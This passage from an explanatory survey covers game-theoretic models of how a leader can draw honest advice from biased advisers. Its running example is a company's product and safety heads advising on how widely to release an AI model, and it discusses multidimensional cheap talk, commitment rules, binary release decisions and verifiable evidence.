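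Neither adviser gains by lying, because any lie would move her decision too far. The head of product would like 0.503, but changing his digit can only move her to another cell ending in 7. The next one up is cell 57, which would give 0.575. That is 0.072 from what he wants, while the truth leaves him 0.028 away. The head of safety would like 0.443. The nearest lower cell he can make her choose is 38, which would give 0.385. That is 0.058 from what he wants, while the truth leaves him 0.032 away.

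If neither adviser makes a mistake, the leader's loss is 0.000008, compared with 0.0097 if she heard only one of them. But a mistake can lead her to a cell anywhere on the scale, and she cannot detect it. If each adviser has a 1 percent chance of having seen a random number, her loss is about 0.003, nearly all of it from mistakes.

Ambrus and Lu prove that the leader can get as close as she likes to full revelation as mistakes become rarer, provided the scale is long enough compared with the biases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labelling above stops working at biases of about 0.06, however many cells the leader uses. The result is consistent with Battaglini, who had ruled out exact revelation but had not asked how close advisers could come to it. A product team would never think of briefing its leader this way, and Ambrus and Lu accept that the labels are artificial. They offer the scheme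 mainly as a recipe for a leader who can design the procedure but can't commit to a decision in advance.

The scheme breaks down if both advisers measure the state with a small error each time, which is probably closer to how real teams go wrong. Suppose θ is 0.470, on the boundary between cells 46 and 47. The head of safety measures 0.468 and says 6, while the head of product measures 0.472 and says 1. Only cell 56 fits both answers, so the leader picks 0.565. Advisers whose measurements fall near a boundary would therefore rather say something else. Their colleagues must then allow for that, and honest reporting can fail far from the boundary too.

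Ambrus and Lu offer two ways to handle small measurement errors. In one, the advisers report to an impartial mediator, who sometimes induces a disastrous decision if the two measurements are too far apart for both to be honest. The leader then learns both measurements exactly, but the proof needs a scale without limits so that the disaster can be bad enough to deter lying. The other works on a long but limited scale, for a narrower range of errors. One adviser first announces where the cell boundaries should go, so that a single cell covers everything his colleague could have measured, and then both report their parts of the label. Ambrus and Lu leave open how much two advisers can reveal in a single round of direct talk when both measure with error.

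### Advisers with different evidence

In the models so far, the advisers' errors are small or rare, so an honest report from either one would be almost enough to identify the state. In the early 1990s, the political scientist David Austen-Smith instead assumed that each adviser sees only a sample of evidence about the state. Battaglini considers this assumption more realistic but harder to analyse.

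For example, suppose each team runs one trial of the new model, and a trial passes with probability θ. If the leader hears one honest report, she picks 2/3 after a pass and 1/3 after a failure. A head of product who saw a failure could raise her decision by 1/3 by lying. If his bias is at most 1/6, that is more than he wants, so he tells the truth.

If she hears two honest reports, she picks 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on whether neither, one or both trials passed. A lie by one adviser now moves her choice by only 1/4, so lying is more tempting, and he is honest only if his bias is at most 1/8 in either direction. With biases of 0.15 and −0.15, each adviser would be honest if she consulted him alone, but they would not both be honest if she consulted them together. Her loss is 0.083 with no advice, 0.056 with one honest report and 0.042 with two.

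In this example, the direction of the advisers' biases doesn't matter. The limit of 1/8 applies to the size of each bias, so two heads of product would face the same limit. Conflicting reports prove that somebody lied if both advisers know the state. But when each has run his own trial, honest reports conflict a third of the time, so a conflict doesn't prove a lie and she can't use it to punish anyone.

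Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, describes the same trade-off in a more general model. As the leader combines advice from more advisers, each one becomes less truthful, and full revelation is never possible. She can still come close to it when the advisers' evidence is very precise, or when there are very many advisers with similar biases, even if each has poor evidence. The second case does not require the advisers to have opposing biases. Ambrus and Lu add that the result for precise evidence comes from a decision with several dimensions and requires the leader to start with no idea where the state lies on an unlimited scale.

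The results differ so much because the advisers' knowledge overlaps to different degrees. Ambrus and Lu's advisers know almost the same things, so each can serve as a check on the other, provided the scale is wide enough to make lying against their interest. Austen-Smith's advisers hold separate pieces of evidence that the leader wants to combine. Product and safety teams are probably closer to Austen-Smith's advisers for much of what they know, because one team watches customers and the other tests for misuse.

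### Whom to consult

A leader may do better without a second adviser if adding him can make the first less honest. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult one or two advisers at a small cost. One largely shares her aims but has weaker evidence, while the other is better informed and more biased. Park and Squintani find that she should hire the better-informed adviser whenever he would tell her the truth, and add the other only if the better-informed one would still be honest.

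Suppose the head of product knows whether the state is above or below 1/2, while the head of safety has the result of one trial and a bias of only −0.05. If the decision maker hears only the head of product, she picks 1/4 or 3/4, so a lie from the head of product moves her choice by 0.50. If she also hears an honest account of the trial, the same lie moves her choice by only 0.44. The head of product is therefore honest up to a bias of 0.25 when reporting alone, and up to about 0.22 when both advisers report.

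| Head of product's bias | Whom to consult | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.22 | Both | 0.019 |
| 0.22 to 0.25 | Head of product only | 0.021 |
| Above 0.25 | Head of safety only | 0.056 |

As the head of product becomes more biased, the leader should first drop the head of safety, although nothing about him has changed. If the head of product's bias rises further, she should drop the head of product and bring back the head of safety. Park and Squintani find the same sequence in their model. They suggest that a newly elected leader may do best to rely on experienced officials whose views differ from hers and keep loyal but inexperienced advisers out of the discussion.

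### Advisers whose biases she doesn't know

Park and Squintani also consider a leader who doesn't know how biased the better-informed adviser is. His views may be as close to hers as the other adviser's are, or further away. If she becomes more confident that they are close, she may add the less informed adviser, because she has less reason to worry that the extra evidence will make the better-informed one lie. A larger bias in the less informed adviser, whose bias she knows, can lead her to dismiss the better-informed one, which never happens when she knows both biases.

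Hidden motives also make contradictory reports harder to interpret. If the leader knows that the head of product always wants a wider release, she has some reason to suspect him when he names the higher number. If she doesn't know which adviser has an agenda, a dishonest one can contradict an honest one and leave her unsure whom to believe. The political scientist William Minozzi calls this jamming. As with the advisers' mistakes in Battaglini's model, she has to give some weight to each report, and a liar can exploit that.

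The leader could ask the advisers how biased they are. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) study a leader who does this before anybody learns the state and then hires one adviser to investigate. Each adviser's bias is either low or high. If there is only one candidate, he does not answer truthfully in any useful pure-strategy equilibrium, because a highly biased adviser wants to pass as a mildly biased one. The leader can reward him for admitting his bias by letting him give finer advice afterwards, but any reward large enough to make him honest would also lead a mildly biased adviser to exaggerate his own bias.

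With two candidates, truthful answers are possible under some conditions, because each answer also affects the candidate's chance of being hired. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example in which the leader gains from this competition, even though she hears only one adviser about the state. The gain doesn't depend on the candidates leaning in opposite directions.

Theorists disagree about whether hearing both advisers helps the leader when the advisers' biases are private. It helps in Li's example, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that in a 2016 model by Quement, where advisers speak in turn, the leader does worse as the number of advisers grows.

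### Committing to a response in advance

So far the leader has had to do what seems best to her after reading the memos. Battaglini notes that full revelation would be much easier to achieve if she could commit to a decision rule beforehand, because she could then threaten to make a decision that is bad for everyone if the reports disagree.

One such threat is to toss a coin between no release and release to everybody. Wherever an adviser's preferred decision lies, the coin toss gives him an expected squared loss of at least 1/4. If both advisers tell the truth, his loss is b². He therefore prefers to tell the truth as long as his bias is no larger than 1/2 in either direction, which is twice the limit for equal and opposite biases without commitment. The leader doesn't need to know the size or direction of the biases. But she must be bound by her threat, because with squared losses she would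 always rather pick something in the middle than toss the coin.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Decision rules revealing commonly known events*, prove a more general result with the same limit. A leader can learn anything that is common knowledge between two experts if each expert's bias is smaller than the radius of the smallest ball containing all possible decisions, which is 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds whatever else the experts and the leader believe.

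A company is unlikely to toss a coin over a release, but it might adopt a standing rule that nothing is released unless the two teams agree. The head of product would never trigger this rule, because he always prefers the truth to 0. The head of safety would trigger it whenever the best release is narrower than twice the size of his bias. The leader would learn every state above 2b and choose 0 below it, with a loss of 8b³/3. This loss is 0.0027 at b = 0.1 and 0.021 at b = 0.2, exactly half her loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. She would again have to resist changing her mind. With b = 0.1, she would learn from a disagreement that the state is below 0.2, and would then prefer 0.1 to 0.

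Arbitrators also work under rules that the parties know beforehand, such as final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must adopt one side's proposal unchanged. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Optimal Arbitration*, find that this is the best rule for two privately informed parties who can't compensate each other with money and whose interests are not too closely aligned. The best fallback depends on its purpose. A leader who wants information makes the fallback unpleasant for both advisers. Anbarci and Celik (2025), in *Ideal Default for Resolving Disputes Efficiently*, look for the fallback that best helps the parties, taking into account how well they would do under it.

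A fixed response to disagreement harms the leader when honest advisers make mistakes. If each adviser has a 1 percent chance of having seen a random number, false alarms add nearly 0.007 to her loss under either the coin toss or the no-release rule. If both measure with a small error, two honest reports almost never match exactly, so she would have to treat close reports as agreeing. Each adviser could then shade his number a little without triggering the rule.

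## Theory: decisions with more than one dimension

So far the leader has chosen a single number, but a real release involves several choices, such as how many people get access to the model and how strict its safeguards are. Battaglini proved in 2002 that if a decision has at least two dimensions, two advisers who know the state can nearly always reveal all of it in separate memos, however large their biases. When the decision is a single number from 0 to 1, equal and opposite biases above 1/4 make full revelation impossible.

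The state is now a pair of numbers. The first is the best level of access, from 0 (nobody outside the company) to 1 (everybody), and the second is the best strength of safeguards, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest the company can build). A bias is also a pair, and the loss is the average sum of the squared errors on the two issues. Battaglini's result assumes that neither scale has limits, so for now the numbers can also be below 0 or above 1.

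### Following each adviser where he agrees with the leader

Suppose the head of product wants access to be 0.2 wider than the leader does but agrees with her about safeguards, so his bias is (0.2, 0). The head of safety wants safeguards to be 0.2 stronger but agrees with her about access, so his bias is (0, 0.2). The leader asks both for the state, then follows the head of safety on access and the head of product on safeguards.

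If the state is (0.3, 0.6), the head of product wants (0.5, 0.6). He would like wider access, but the decision maker ignores what he writes about it. He can influence only the safeguards, and they both want those at 0.6, so he tells the truth. Likewise, the head of safety can influence only access, agrees with her about it, and tells the truth. Even if the head of product wanted access to be wider by 20 instead of 0.2, he would gain nothing by lying about safeguards.

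Battaglini opens his paper with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter regulation talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents talked about jobs in the car industry. On the simplest reading of his rule, the House should have asked the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health. But each side probably knew more about its own subject, and the model does not include that difference.

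### When both advisers are biased on both issues

A product team may also want weaker safeguards, because strict ones annoy customers. A safety team may also want narrower access. Suppose the biases are (0.2, −0.1) for the head of product and (−0.1, 0.2) for the head of safety. If the state is (0.3, 0.6), the head of product wants (0.5, 0.5) and the head of safety wants (0.2, 0.8). The previous rule now fails, because the head of product would understate the safeguards and the head of safety would understate the access.

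But the head of product can still be trusted in one direction, at right angles to his bias. Moving the decision that way adds 0.2 to safeguards for every 0.1 it adds to access. He likes the wider access and dislikes the stronger safeguards, and for a small move away from the truth, the gain and the loss cancel. For the head of safety, the corresponding direction adds 0.2 to access for every 0.1 it adds to safeguards.

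The leader can confine each adviser to his own harmless direction by asking him for the state as measured along the other adviser's bias. With a for access and s for safeguards, the reports are:

- The head of product reports 2s − a, which is high when the facts favour strong safeguards and narrow access.
- The head of safety reports 2a − s, which is high when the facts favour wide access and weak safeguards.

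In effect, each adviser has to tell her how strong the case is for what his colleague wants. When the state is (0.3, 0.6), the head of product reports 0.9 and the head of safety reports 0. The leader then solves the two equations:

a = (2 × safety's report + product's report) / 3 = 0.3

s = (2 × product's report + safety's report) / 3 = 0.6

Neither adviser can do better by changing his report:

| Reports (product, safety) | Decision (access, safeguards) | Liar's distance from what he wants |
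|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0 (both honest) | (0.30, 0.60) | 0.224 for each adviser |
| 0.75, 0 (product lies) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0.250 |
| 1.05, 0 (product lies) | (0.35, 0.70) | 0.250 |
| 0.90, −0.15 (safety lies) | (0.20, 0.55) | 0.250 |
| 0.90, 0.15 (safety lies) | (0.40, 0.65) | 0.250 |

If the head of safety reports honestly, his report fixes 2a − s, and the head of product can only move the decision along a line through the true state at right angles to his own bias. The true state is the point on that line nearest to what the head of product wants. If he misstates his number by x, his squared loss rises by 5x²/9, regardless of the size of his bias. Both advisers would still report the same numbers if both biases were a hundred times larger.

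As with the cell labels that Ambrus and Lu proposed, the advisers' reports can't contradict each other, so the leader can't detect an honest mistake. This is how Battaglini avoids his own objection to full revelation on a single scale.

Neither adviser needs to know how biased the other is, but everyone must know the direction of both biases, because the questions depend on it. Battaglini used this to defend the theory that congressional committees exist to inform the full chamber. Critics had pointed out that many committees hold much stronger views than the chamber does. In his model, the distance between a committee's views and the chamber's doesn't matter, as long as the committees' biases don't lie along the same line.

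### Secret deals and overheard reports

In this example, the advisers would both prefer slightly wider access with slightly stronger safeguards. A decision of (0.35, 0.65) would leave each of them 0.212 from what he wants instead of 0.224. They could get this decision if the head of product reported 0.95 and the head of safety 0.05. But if the head of product expects his colleague to report 0.05, he does better by reporting 0.86, which leaves him 0.201 away. Battaglini proves that with squared losses, at least one adviser always has a reason to break such a deal.

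However, the advisers must not hear each other. Suppose the head of safety goes first and says −0.4 instead of 0. If the head of product answered honestly, access would fall to 0.03. He can raise it only by overstating the case for safeguards, so he says 1.22, and the decision is (0.14, 0.68). That is 0.134 from what the head of safety wants, so the head of safety gains by lying. When the two biases are at right angles, as in the simple case, the order of speaking doesn't matter. Otherwise, Battaglini needs a further condition on the directions of the biases to get full revelation from advisers who speak in turn.

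### Exactly opposite biases

Now suppose that the head of product's bias is (0.2, −0.1) and the head of safety's is (−0.2, 0.1). A direction at right angles to one bias is also at right angles to the other, so the method asks both advisers about the same quantity, 2a − s, and the leader gets one equation instead of two. If both report that 2a − s is 0, the state could be (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.6) or (0.4, 0.8). The advisers also want to move this quantity in opposite directions, which is the same problem as on a single scale.

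In theory, the method works as long as the two biases are not exactly opposed. If the head of safety's bias is (−0.20, 0.11), the head of product reports 1.1s − 2a, the head of safety reports 2a − s, and the two reports add up to 0.1s. The leader has to multiply that sum by ten to find s, which also multiplies any error in it by ten. An error of 0.01 in the head of product's report changes safeguards by 0.1 and access by 0.05, compared with 0.007 and 0.003 in the earlier example. The method is therefore much less sensitive to errors when the advisers care about different issues than when they want opposite things on every issue.

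### Linked issues

Learning about one issue often changes the leader's view of another. In *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin (2007) show that this limits how much advisers can communicate.

The problem is easiest to see with one adviser. Suppose the leader hears only the head of product, whose bias is (0.2, 0), and asks him about safeguards. She knows that models which need strong safeguards usually need narrow access, so she sets access at 1 minus whatever he reports. If the state is (0.2, 0.8), he wants (0.4, 0.8). If he honestly reports 0.8, she picks (0.2, 0.8), which is 0.2 away from what he wants. If he says 0.7, she picks (0.3, 0.7), which is only 0.14 away. He therefore lies about safeguards, on which he agrees with her, to widen access.

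A single adviser can sometimes overcome this. In an earlier working paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin describe an adviser who is equally biased on two issues and cares equally about both, while the leader considers every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely. However biased he is, the adviser can truthfully report the difference between the two numbers, because any lie that raises the leader's estimate of one lowers the estimate of the other by the same amount. The leader's loss falls from 0.167 to 0.083. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) also finds conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues.

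Levy and Razin show that such equilibria are fragile when biases are large. If the adviser in their example cares even slightly more about one issue than the other, he conveys nothing once his bias is large enough. In the *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (Levy and Razin, 2007), they prove a more general limit for one adviser. Under a condition on how the issues are linked, a leader who hears a sufficiently biased adviser almost always chooses from a fixed number of decisions, in some cases only one.

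A second adviser normally removes the difficulty. If the head of safety tells the leader exactly how wide access should be, the leader has no reason to infer anything about access from the head of product's report on safeguards. But this works only if the head of safety's information is exact. In their published paper, Levy and Razin also consider several advisers with noisy information.

Suppose the head of safety can only estimate the best level of access. The leader gives his estimate a weight of 0.9 and what the safeguards imply a weight of 0.1. Each 0.1 by which the head of product understates the safeguards now widens access by 0.01. If the leader takes the head of product's report at face value, he understates the safeguards by about 0.02 when his access bias is 0.2, and by about 0.2 when it is 2. If she corrects for this, he understates them further, as a single biased adviser would.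 The size of the bias therefore matters again, though it was irrelevant in Battaglini's original result.

Battaglini's later result for advisers with very precise evidence avoids this problem because it assumes that the leader starts with no idea where the state lies and so has no reason to link the two issues.

### Limits on what the leader can choose

Access and safeguards do have limits, which cause a different problem. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) illustrates it with a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker follows the right-wing analyst on education and the left-wing analyst on the military. If the best shares are 50 percent for education and 40 percent for the military,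 the right-wing analyst might claim that education needs 70 percent. The two reports would then total 110 percent of the budget, so they can't both be true, and the policymaker again has to decide how to handle a contradiction.

Spending the whole budget on healthcare is a good answer in this case. Neither analyst, however biased, would prefer that to what she would do if she knew the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the set of possible decisions has limits, full revelation is possible for biases of any size only if some possible decision is the worst in the direction of both biases.

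The simple release example passes this test. If the head of product wants only wider access and the head of safety wants only stronger safeguards, the worst decision for both is no access and no safeguards. But if the head of product also wants weaker safeguards and the head of safety also wants narrower access, no decision is the worst for both.

Suppose the biases are again (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2), and the best release is (0.5, 1), with the strictest safeguards the company can build. The honest reports are 1.5 and 0. The head of product wants (0.7, 0.9), which is 0.224 from the best release. If he reports 2.1 instead of 1.5 and the other report is still 0, the leader's equations give (0.7, 1.4), which is impossible. If she then picks the nearest possible decision, (0.7, 1), the result is only 0.1 from what he wants. Normally he would have to accept stronger safeguards in return for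 wider access, but here they can't get any stronger.

With biases this small, the leader could deter him by answering an impossible pair of reports with a decision far from what either adviser wants. If both biases were more than five times larger, no response to the reports would work. When the state is (0, 1), meaning the model should stay inside the company with the strictest safeguards, the head of product would prefer every other possible decision to that one. The leader would have to choose (0, 1) whenever the head of safety named that state, whatever the head of product said. But then the head of safety would also name (0, 1) when the state was really (0.1, 1). Ambrus and Takahashi show that further rounds of discussion don't help either if the biases are large enough.

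Ambrus and Takahashi's results imply that, even if the advisers' biases are small, the leader can learn every state only by overreacting to some tiny disagreements, as on a single scale. They also prove that if she refuses to overreact, two advisers can still always improve on no advice under mild conditions, however large their biases, as long as those biases are not exactly opposite.

### Advisers whose biases have unknown directions

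Battaglini's rule also fails if the leader is wrong about the direction of a bias. Suppose she thinks the head of product's bias is (0.2, −0.1), but he agrees with her about safeguards, so his bias is (0.2, 0). When the state is (0.3, 0.6), he reports 1.02 instead of 0.9, and she picks (0.34, 0.68). If his bias were (2, 0), her error would be ten times as large.

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study a leader who knows only a range of directions in which each adviser may be biased, and the bias could be any size. They look for rules under which small disagreements have small effects. They find that, under mild technical conditions, whenever full revelation is possible in this setting, it is possible with such a rule.

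They call their rule the min rule. Suppose the leader knows only that neither adviser wants less access or weaker safeguards than she does. The head of product may care mainly about access and the head of safety mainly about safeguards, but she doesn't know the proportions. She asks each for the whole state and takes the lower number on each issue. If the head of product reports (0.6, 0.6) and the head of safety reports (0.5, 0.7), she picks (0.5, 0.6). If the head of safety told the truth, the head of product's lie has only weakened the safeguards. If the head of product told the truth, the head of safety's lie has only narrowed access. Neither lie could have helped the liar, whatever the exact direction of his bias. The rule takes the idea of following the lower report when two advisers lean the same way and extends it to several issues.

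The min rule can't reveal every state to a leader whose head of product wants weaker safeguards and whose head of safety wants narrower access, at least if their biases might be large. With biases in the directions of the earlier example, she can punish both advisers at once only by choosing less access and weaker safeguards, which is impossible when the best decision is already no access. Meyer and colleagues prove that edges like this one determine whether full revelation is possible. If the leader can punish small lies at every smooth point on the edge of the set of possible decisions, she can deter large lies everywhere. Uncertainty about the directions of the biases doesn't prevent full revelation if this test holds for every pair of directions in the combined range she considers possible.

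Similar reports lead to similar decisions, so the min rule does little damage when honest advisers make small errors. But Meyer and colleagues assume that nobody expects such errors. An adviser who thought his colleague might have measured too high would have a reason to raise his own numbers, because the leader always takes the lower number.

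## Theory: a yes-or-no release decided on advice alone

In theory, two advisers with opposing biases can tell a leader almost everything they know if she can choose any degree of release for a model, from none to full. They can tell her much less if she can only release it or hold it back.

Suppose the state θ is the model's readiness, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The leader gains θ − 0.5 from a release and nothing from holding, so she wants a release if θ is above 0.5. The head of product wants one if θ is above 0.3, and the head of safety only if θ is above 0.8. Both know θ. Their preferences match those of advisers with biases of 0.2 and −0.3 in the earlier model, except that only the decisions 0 and 1 are available. With the full scale of decisions available, biases of that size are just small enough that separate memos can fully reveal θ.

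### One adviser

The head of product wants the highest possible chance of a release whether θ is 0.35 or 0.95. He therefore has only two useful messages, "release" and "hold". Best, Quigley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divide and Confer* that listening to one fully informed adviser about such a choice amounts to letting him make it.

If the leader follows the head of product, she releases models with θ between 0.3 and 0.5, which she should have held. Her average gain is 0.105, compared with 0.125 if she knew θ. If she follows the head of safety, she misses the good releases with θ between 0.5 and 0.8, and her average gain is 0.08.

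*When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) shows that a single adviser can influence a choice between two options only if he and the leader agree on the first option in some states of the world and on the second in others. Advice from a head of product who wanted to release every model would therefore give the leader no information.

### Two advisers

If the leader consults both, they agree on holding when θ is below 0.3 and on releasing when it is above 0.8. Between those points, the head of product says "release" and the head of safety says "hold". The average θ in this range is 0.55, so the leader releases the model, as she would have on the head of product's advice alone.

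The result changes if bad releases hurt her three times as much. Releasing then has a negative average payoff over the range where the advisers disagree, so she holds, as the head of safety alone would have advised.

| Who advises | Leader's average gain | If bad releases cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Product alone | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| Safety alone | 0.080 | 0.080 |
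| Both | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| Nobody, but she knows θ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In both columns, two advisers are worth as much as the better one alone. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) analyse the same model with general thresholds in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, and their formulas give the same figures. They call this the natural informative outcome but not the only one. As usual with cheap talk, the leader might also ignore both advisers or listen only to the worse one.

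### Why their disagreement is uninformative

No more elaborate equilibrium can improve on these figures. However the leader responds to the memos, each pair of memos leads to some chance of release. At θ = 0.4, the head of product wants to maximize that chance and the head of safety wants to minimize it. The strength of their preferences doesn't matter, because neither loses anything by writing one memo rather than another. They are therefore playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses.

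In every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the average outcome is the same number, called the value of the game. Here, the value is the probability that the model is released. The advisers can send the same memos at θ = 0.7 as at θ = 0.4, the leader responds to them in the same way, and each adviser wants the same outcome. The game and its value are therefore the same, so the model is equally likely to be released in both cases, even though the leader should hold it at 0.4 and release it at 0.7.

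This limits her gain. Call the value v. At best, she always holds below 0.3 and always releases above 0.8, which is worth 0.08. The range in between adds 0.025v, so her gain is at most 0.105, when v = 1. If bad releases cause three times the loss, the range adds −0.015v, and her gain is at most 0.08, when v = 0.

When the decision maker can choose from a full scale of options, she can deter lies by responding to conflicting advice with a decision that both advisers dislike. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, notes that she has no such decision when there are only two options. Whichever she chooses when the advisers disagree, one of them gets what he wants.

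### Speaking order, rebuttals and rules set in advance

If the advisers speak in turn, the value of the game may change, but it still doesn't vary with θ between 0.3 and 0.8. Rounds of rebuttal don't help either, for the same reason.

In a yes-or-no choice, an adviser may be unable to make a challenge that passes Krishna and Morgan's self-serving test. Suppose the head of safety says that θ is 0.45 and the head of product replies that it is 0.6. The head of product would still want a release if θ were 0.45, so his challenge is self-serving and the leader should dismiss it. On the full scale, he could have passed the test by proposing a wide enough release, but here he can't ask for more than a release. Two advisers who would count as moderates on the full scale therefore produce the crossfire effect in a yes-or-no choice.

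Committing to a rule in advance doesn't help the leader either. The argument above doesn't require her responses to be in her own interest, so it covers every rule she could announce. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.8, a rule can set the chance of release at any level, but it can't make that chance depend on θ. Threatening to toss a coin if the advisers disagree worked on the full scale, but it fails here because one of them would welcome the toss. At θ = 0.6, for example, the head of safety would prefer a coin toss to a certain release.

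Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions*, study rules set in advance for two advisers who want opposite decisions in every state, using the same link to zero-sum games. They prove that under any rule that keeps both advisers honest, each adviser's expected chance of getting his way does not depend on what he knows or reports. If the advisers' information is too closely correlated, the only such rules ignore both advisers.

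### When a second adviser is still worth having

A second adviser helps if the leader doesn't yet know which adviser she will want to follow. Suppose a bad release is equally likely to cause the normal loss or three times that loss, and she learns which only after choosing whom to consult. On average, she gains 0.085 by consulting only the head of product, 0.080 by consulting only the head of safety, and 0.0925 by consulting both.

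The leader doesn't benefit from making the second adviser more extreme to balance the first. When a bad release does three times the normal harm, she gains 0.105 from hearing both advisers if the head of safety's threshold is 0.7, and 0.08 if it is 0.8. At 0.9, he objects to so many good models that she does better to follow the head of product whenever the two disagree, and she gains 0.065. Sanesi and Vaccari find more generally that a more biased second adviser never helps the leader in this kind of equilibrium.

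### Adding a pilot

The argument depends on the leader having only two options. Suppose the leader can also run a pilot, a release half as wide as the full one. If everybody valued a pilot at exactly half a release, it would be equivalent to a coin toss between releasing and holding, and adding it would change nothing. But with the squared losses of the earlier sections, each of the three people values a pilot at 0.125 more than half a release. The leader would then prefer to hold below 0.25, run a pilot between 0.25 and 0.75, and release above 0.75.

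If the leader runs a pilot whenever the two teams disagree, they have a reason to disagree almost all the time. The head of product can turn a hold into a pilot by saying "release", and he prefers the pilot at any θ above 0.05. The head of safety can turn a full release into a pilot by saying "hold", and he always prefers the pilot. The leader therefore runs a pilot at every θ above 0.05 and learns hardly anything.

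She does much better if a disagreement leads to something both advisers dislike. Suppose she asks each of them separately whether θ is below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.8, or above 0.8. She commits to holding if both say it is below 0.25, running a pilot if both say it is in between, and releasing if both say it is above 0.8. If their answers differ, she tosses a coin between holding and a full release. At θ = 0.6, both advisers prefer a pilot to the coin toss, so neither gains by lying. At every other θ, both likewise prefer the decision that truthful answers lead to. The upper boundary has to be 0.8 because between 0.75 and 0.8 the head of safety would rather have the coin toss than a full release.

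| With a pilot available | Leader's average gain |
|---|---|
| No advice, always a pilot | 0.1250 |
| Both advise, pilot if they disagree | 0.1306 |
| Product alone | 0.1363 |
| Both advise, coin toss if they disagree | 0.1556 |
| She knows θ | 0.1563 |

If she responds to disagreement with the pilot, two advisers are worth less to her than the head of product alone. If she responds with the coin toss, they give her nearly everything she could get from knowing θ. Even if she can't commit, there is an equilibrium with the same decisions, but it relies on strange beliefs. For example, if the head of product recommended a pilot and the head of safety recommended holding, she would have to release the model to everybody.

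Much of the benefit comes from the pilot itself. Always running a pilot, without any advice, is worth 0.125, the same as perfect knowledge was worth when she could only release or hold. The model leaves out anything she might learn from watching the pilot.

Kamada and Siththaranjan find that when the leader has more than two options, even an adviser whose preferences are completely opposed to hers may say something informative. But if there are only two possible states, his advice never makes her better off.

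### Advisers who know different things

The argument also assumes that both advisers know θ. If each knows something the other can't predict, the leader can sometimes learn from them even if they disagree about every release.

*Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents* (Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a model release. Suppose the head of product knows whether customers will use the model for coding or for medicine, and the head of safety knows in which of the two it is reliable. All four combinations are equally likely, and the leader wants to release the model only if the two fields match. Each adviser expects a match half the time whatever he says, so neither gains or loses by lying. If both are honest, the leader can make the right decision every time. But even a slight correlation between the two fields makes the scheme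 fail. If the model is more often reliable in the field that customers want, a head of safety who knows that it is good at coding will say "medicine" to make a match less likely.

How the two pieces of information combine also matters. Suppose the head of product knows the benefit of a release and the head of safety knows the harm. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the leader's gain is the benefit minus the harm, no rule lets her do better by consulting two advisers who always want opposite things. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that this holds whenever her gain is the sum of one part that depends only on the first adviser's information and another that depends only on the second's.

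If instead all mistakes are equally bad, she can make the right choice 75 percent of the time. The best rule is to side with the adviser who makes the stronger case, unless the gap between the two cases is more than one half, in which case she sides with the weaker one. This gives each adviser an even chance of winning whatever he reports. She is right when the gap is small and wrong when it is more than one half, so if the size of her mistakes mattered, her gains and losses would cancel exactly. If she cannot commit to a rule in advance, she can still be right about 59 percent of the time.

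Splitting information between advisers can help even if they lean the same way. In an example from Best and colleagues, two advisers always want the leader to accept a proposal, and each knows half of what determines its value. A single adviser who knew both halves would tell her nothing. With two, she can commit to rejecting proposals that they report as bad, accepting middling ones, and accepting good ones only a third of the time. An adviser who exaggerates then risks making a middling proposal look good, which would lower its chance of being accepted.

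### Other ways out

If a release involves several issues, the leader can still ask each adviser about those where he agrees with her, as long as his answers don't affect whether she releases the model.

The result changes if both advisers can prove what θ is. The head of product will prove it whenever the leader should release the model but would otherwise hold it, and the head of safety will prove it whenever she should hold the model but would otherwise release it. Sanesi and Vaccari show that the leader then makes the right decision in every equilibrium, which is worth the full 0.125 in this example. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) similarly finds that zero-sum competition benefits a single decision maker when the two sides persuade her with experiments instead of cheap talk.

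The argument also fails if lying harms the adviser, because he will accept more harm to change the decision when θ is far from his threshold than when it is close.

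## Theory: claims that can be checked and evidence that must be found

So far, advisers could say anything, regardless of what they knew. Real advisers often bring test results, logs and customer data, which they can leave out of a memo but would find hard to fake. A *checkable claim* is one backed by such evidence. A leader can learn everything her advisers know from checkable claims, even when she would learn nothing from the same advisers' cheap talk, but only if she can be sure they have the evidence.

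### Advisers who can prove what they know

Suppose the head of product knows θ and can prove any true statement about it. The leader knows that he wants a wider release than she does, so she can assume that θ is the lowest value his evidence allows. If he proves only that θ is between 0.3 and 0.9, she picks 0.3. When θ is 0.5, his best response is to prove that it is at least 0.5, and she learns it exactly. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) shows that this is the only possible outcome when the leader knows which way the adviser leans, however biased he is, so she does not need a second adviser.

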